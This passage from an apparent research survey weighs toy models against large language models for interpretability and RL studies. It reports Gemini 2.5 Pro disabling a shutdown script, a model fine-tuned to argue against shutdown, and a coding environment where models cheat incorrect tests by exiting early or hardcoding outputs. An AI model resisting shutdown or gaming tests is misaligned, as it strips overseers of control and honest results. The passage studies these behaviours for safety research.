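Other toy models of reinforcement learning are more abstract. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to study when training favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about the reward, over behaviour that happens to earn it. It proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough variety can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Transformers trained from scratch would be a natural way to test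 these ideas, because a researcher could control the variety of tasks and the starting probability.

### The disagreement over toy models

The early case for small models was partly about toy language models, which have only a few layers but train on ordinary text and code. Supporters hoped to find circuits that recur in larger models, and induction heads soon provided an example. They also expected to learn which concepts and tools are useful for analysing a network. They were less confident about algorithmic tasks. Language models do use periodic features for addition, so it was too pessimistic to guess, as one supporter did, that none of the Fourier analysis from modular addition would generalise to other problems.

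Nanda's study of modular addition attempted complete reverse-engineering. By the end of 2025, his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from that goal, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now prefers problems directly connected to the safety of advanced AI, with an objective task to measure progress. It considers toy models, tiny language models and models deliberately built to misbehave so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. The team does not rule out such projects, but wants a more convincing justification for them.

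Much of the argument is about timing. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and thinks there is a substantial chance of artificial general intelligence within two to five. Large models have also started to show behaviour that researchers could previously only imagine, such as acting differently when tested, so there is less need for small models as stand-ins.

Large models can also be easier to investigate in one respect than networks that output only sums or chess moves, because they write out their reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team read its reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its tasks or allow the shutdown. After they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

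*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that illustrate a method. The worry behind this is reasonable, because someone who publishes a neat result on a small network and leaves others to test whether it transfers may find that nobody does.

Each of these arguments has drawn replies. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published within days of the DeepMind post, argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing because it makes it easier to find out what is really going on in a model. As evidence of technical progress, it reports that newer methods find circuits orders of magnitude simpler than in 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple language task. One commenter wanted to go further and understand one-layer models completely before moving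 to two layers and then four.

Another reply, from *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is that when every method must beat a practical baseline, the work that survives is whatever scored well, which may not be what produced understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly argues that the people behind the most important discoveries in basic science could rarely have said in advance what those discoveries would be good for. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

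DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders can support the case for either practical tasks or synthetic benchmarks. The team says it learned little in the first six months because it had measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, not whether they helped with a task. Testing them on either practical tasks or synthetic data with known features would have revealed the problem sooner. A synthetic benchmark also gives objective feedback, but it doesn't show whether finding the features would make a language model safer.

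The disagreement about toy models is therefore narrower than it sounds. DeepMind accepts a correct prediction about the effect of an intervention as evidence of understanding, provided the question matters for safety. Researchers can make such a prediction about a language model by studying a small network, as the copying experiments showed. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations with different trade-offs, and they list as an open problem when mechanistic understanding is necessary. Until someone solves that problem, a project that goes straight from a small network to a test on a large one is easier to defend than one that stops at the small network.

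### Fine-tuning a pretrained model on a simple behaviour

A researcher can also keep the pretrained model and simplify only the behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, to put its final answers in a box. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.) All the training examples were mathematics problems, and the test was whether the model would also box its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. In some versions, each training response began with an extra sentence:

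| Training responses | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answer only | 10.3% |
| Neutral sentence, then boxed answer | 62.5% |
| Stated reason, then boxed answer | 94.5% |
| Stated reason, with no direct training on the boxed answer | 97.4% |

The reason given in the response was simply that the model always puts its final answer in a box. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that once the model writes this sentence, it tends to act consistently with it. They got good results even when the sentence appeared later in the response, and inserting it at test time also made boxing more likely.

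The neutral sentence described the question as one of a larger set of problems and did not mention boxes. The researchers have no explanation for its effect. Results with other unrelated sentences ranged from 21.5% to 62.5%, so the wording matters too. Perhaps the model learned to begin every response with the sentence, which then cued the rest of the learned format. One could test this by preventing the model from writing the sentence and checking whether the boxes disappear.

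Pretraining may be complicating even this simple behaviour, as it did on the text gridworlds, because the model could already have associations with a phrase like "a larger set of problems".

The advantage of a pretrained model is that researchers can study concepts that a network trained only on artificial strings lacks, such as shutdown. De la Fuente and Conmy also trained one 4-billion-parameter model to favour animal welfare and another to argue against being shut down. In both cases, training on responses with more explicit reasons produced stronger behaviour on new prompts. These comparisons were less clean than the one with boxes, because the versions without the specific reason still contained practical reasons, which for self-preservation included arguments for keeping the model running.

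Which model wrote the training text also mattered. The trained model showed the new trait more strongly when GPT-4.1 rewrote the example responses than when the model being trained rewrote them, but it did worse on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. An experimenter who changed both the reasons and the writer at once could easily attribute the effect to the wrong one.

Transfer tests are easier with this method because the toy model and the target are both language models. De la Fuente and Conmy carried lessons between these experiments and the alignment training of a 32-billion-parameter model. Mixing that model's own answers to ordinary questions into the training data preserved the behaviour they wanted and most of the model's ability on GPQA. They also found that later training on harmless data could erase an alignment behaviour without reducing the model's other abilities. The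 usual worry about safety fine-tuning is the reverse, that it hides an unwanted ability without removing it.

### Choosing a setup for reward hacking

A realistic way to study whether reinforcement learning teaches a coding model to cheat on its tests is to train a pretrained model on problems that reward cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an environment of 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model can pass by ending the program before the tests run or by writing the expected outputs directly into its code, and the prompt hints at both tricks. A second version of the environment blocks these tricks, so researchers can compare models trained with and without the opportunity to cheat.

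This setup suits questions about what a cheating model does in other situations. It is less suited to finding out how rarely a model can try a trick and still learn it. That depends on how likely the model was to cheat before reinforcement learning, which the researchers can't change without changing much else. Adding or removing hints, for example, changes how often the model cheats, but also what it knows about the situation.

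A small transformer is the better place to start on that question. The researcher could take the game with the chest and add an action, such as forcing the door, that always earns the reward but gets a hidden score of zero. Several sets of training games would differ only in how often a player forces the door, from perhaps 1 in 20 games to 1 in 20,000. The researcher could then compute the expected number of groups in which this action earns more than the average, and check whether that number predicts which networks learn to cheat.

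The difficulty of the honest route should matter too. In a group of four attempts, suppose that one forces the door and the other three each succeed honestly with probability *p*. The cheating attempt earns 1 and the expected group average is (1 + 3*p*)/4, so its expected advantage is

1 − (1 + 3*p*)/4 = 3(1 − *p*)/4

This is zero if honest attempts always succeed, 0.15 if they succeed 80% of the time, and 0.75 if they always fail. Honest attempts almost always fail when the tests are incorrect, so incorrect tests are good for producing cheating but a poor guide to how often it would arise on ordinary problems. With the small network, the researcher could vary *p* and the starting rate of cheating separately.

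To test transfer, the researcher would then return to the coding problems. They would sample from a pretrained model to estimate how often it cheats before reinforcement learning, use a few runs to find that model's threshold, and predict the outcome of further runs with different group sizes and budgets. The 35-group figure would probably not carry over, since it already varied with the training recipe, but the advantage of many small groups over a few large ones should carry over.

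A small network is a poor starting point for studying whether a model has started to care about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined how strongly a model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader would reward, using four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The chest game has no grader for a network to hold beliefs about, and adding one would mean deciding in advance most of what the experiment was supposed to discover.
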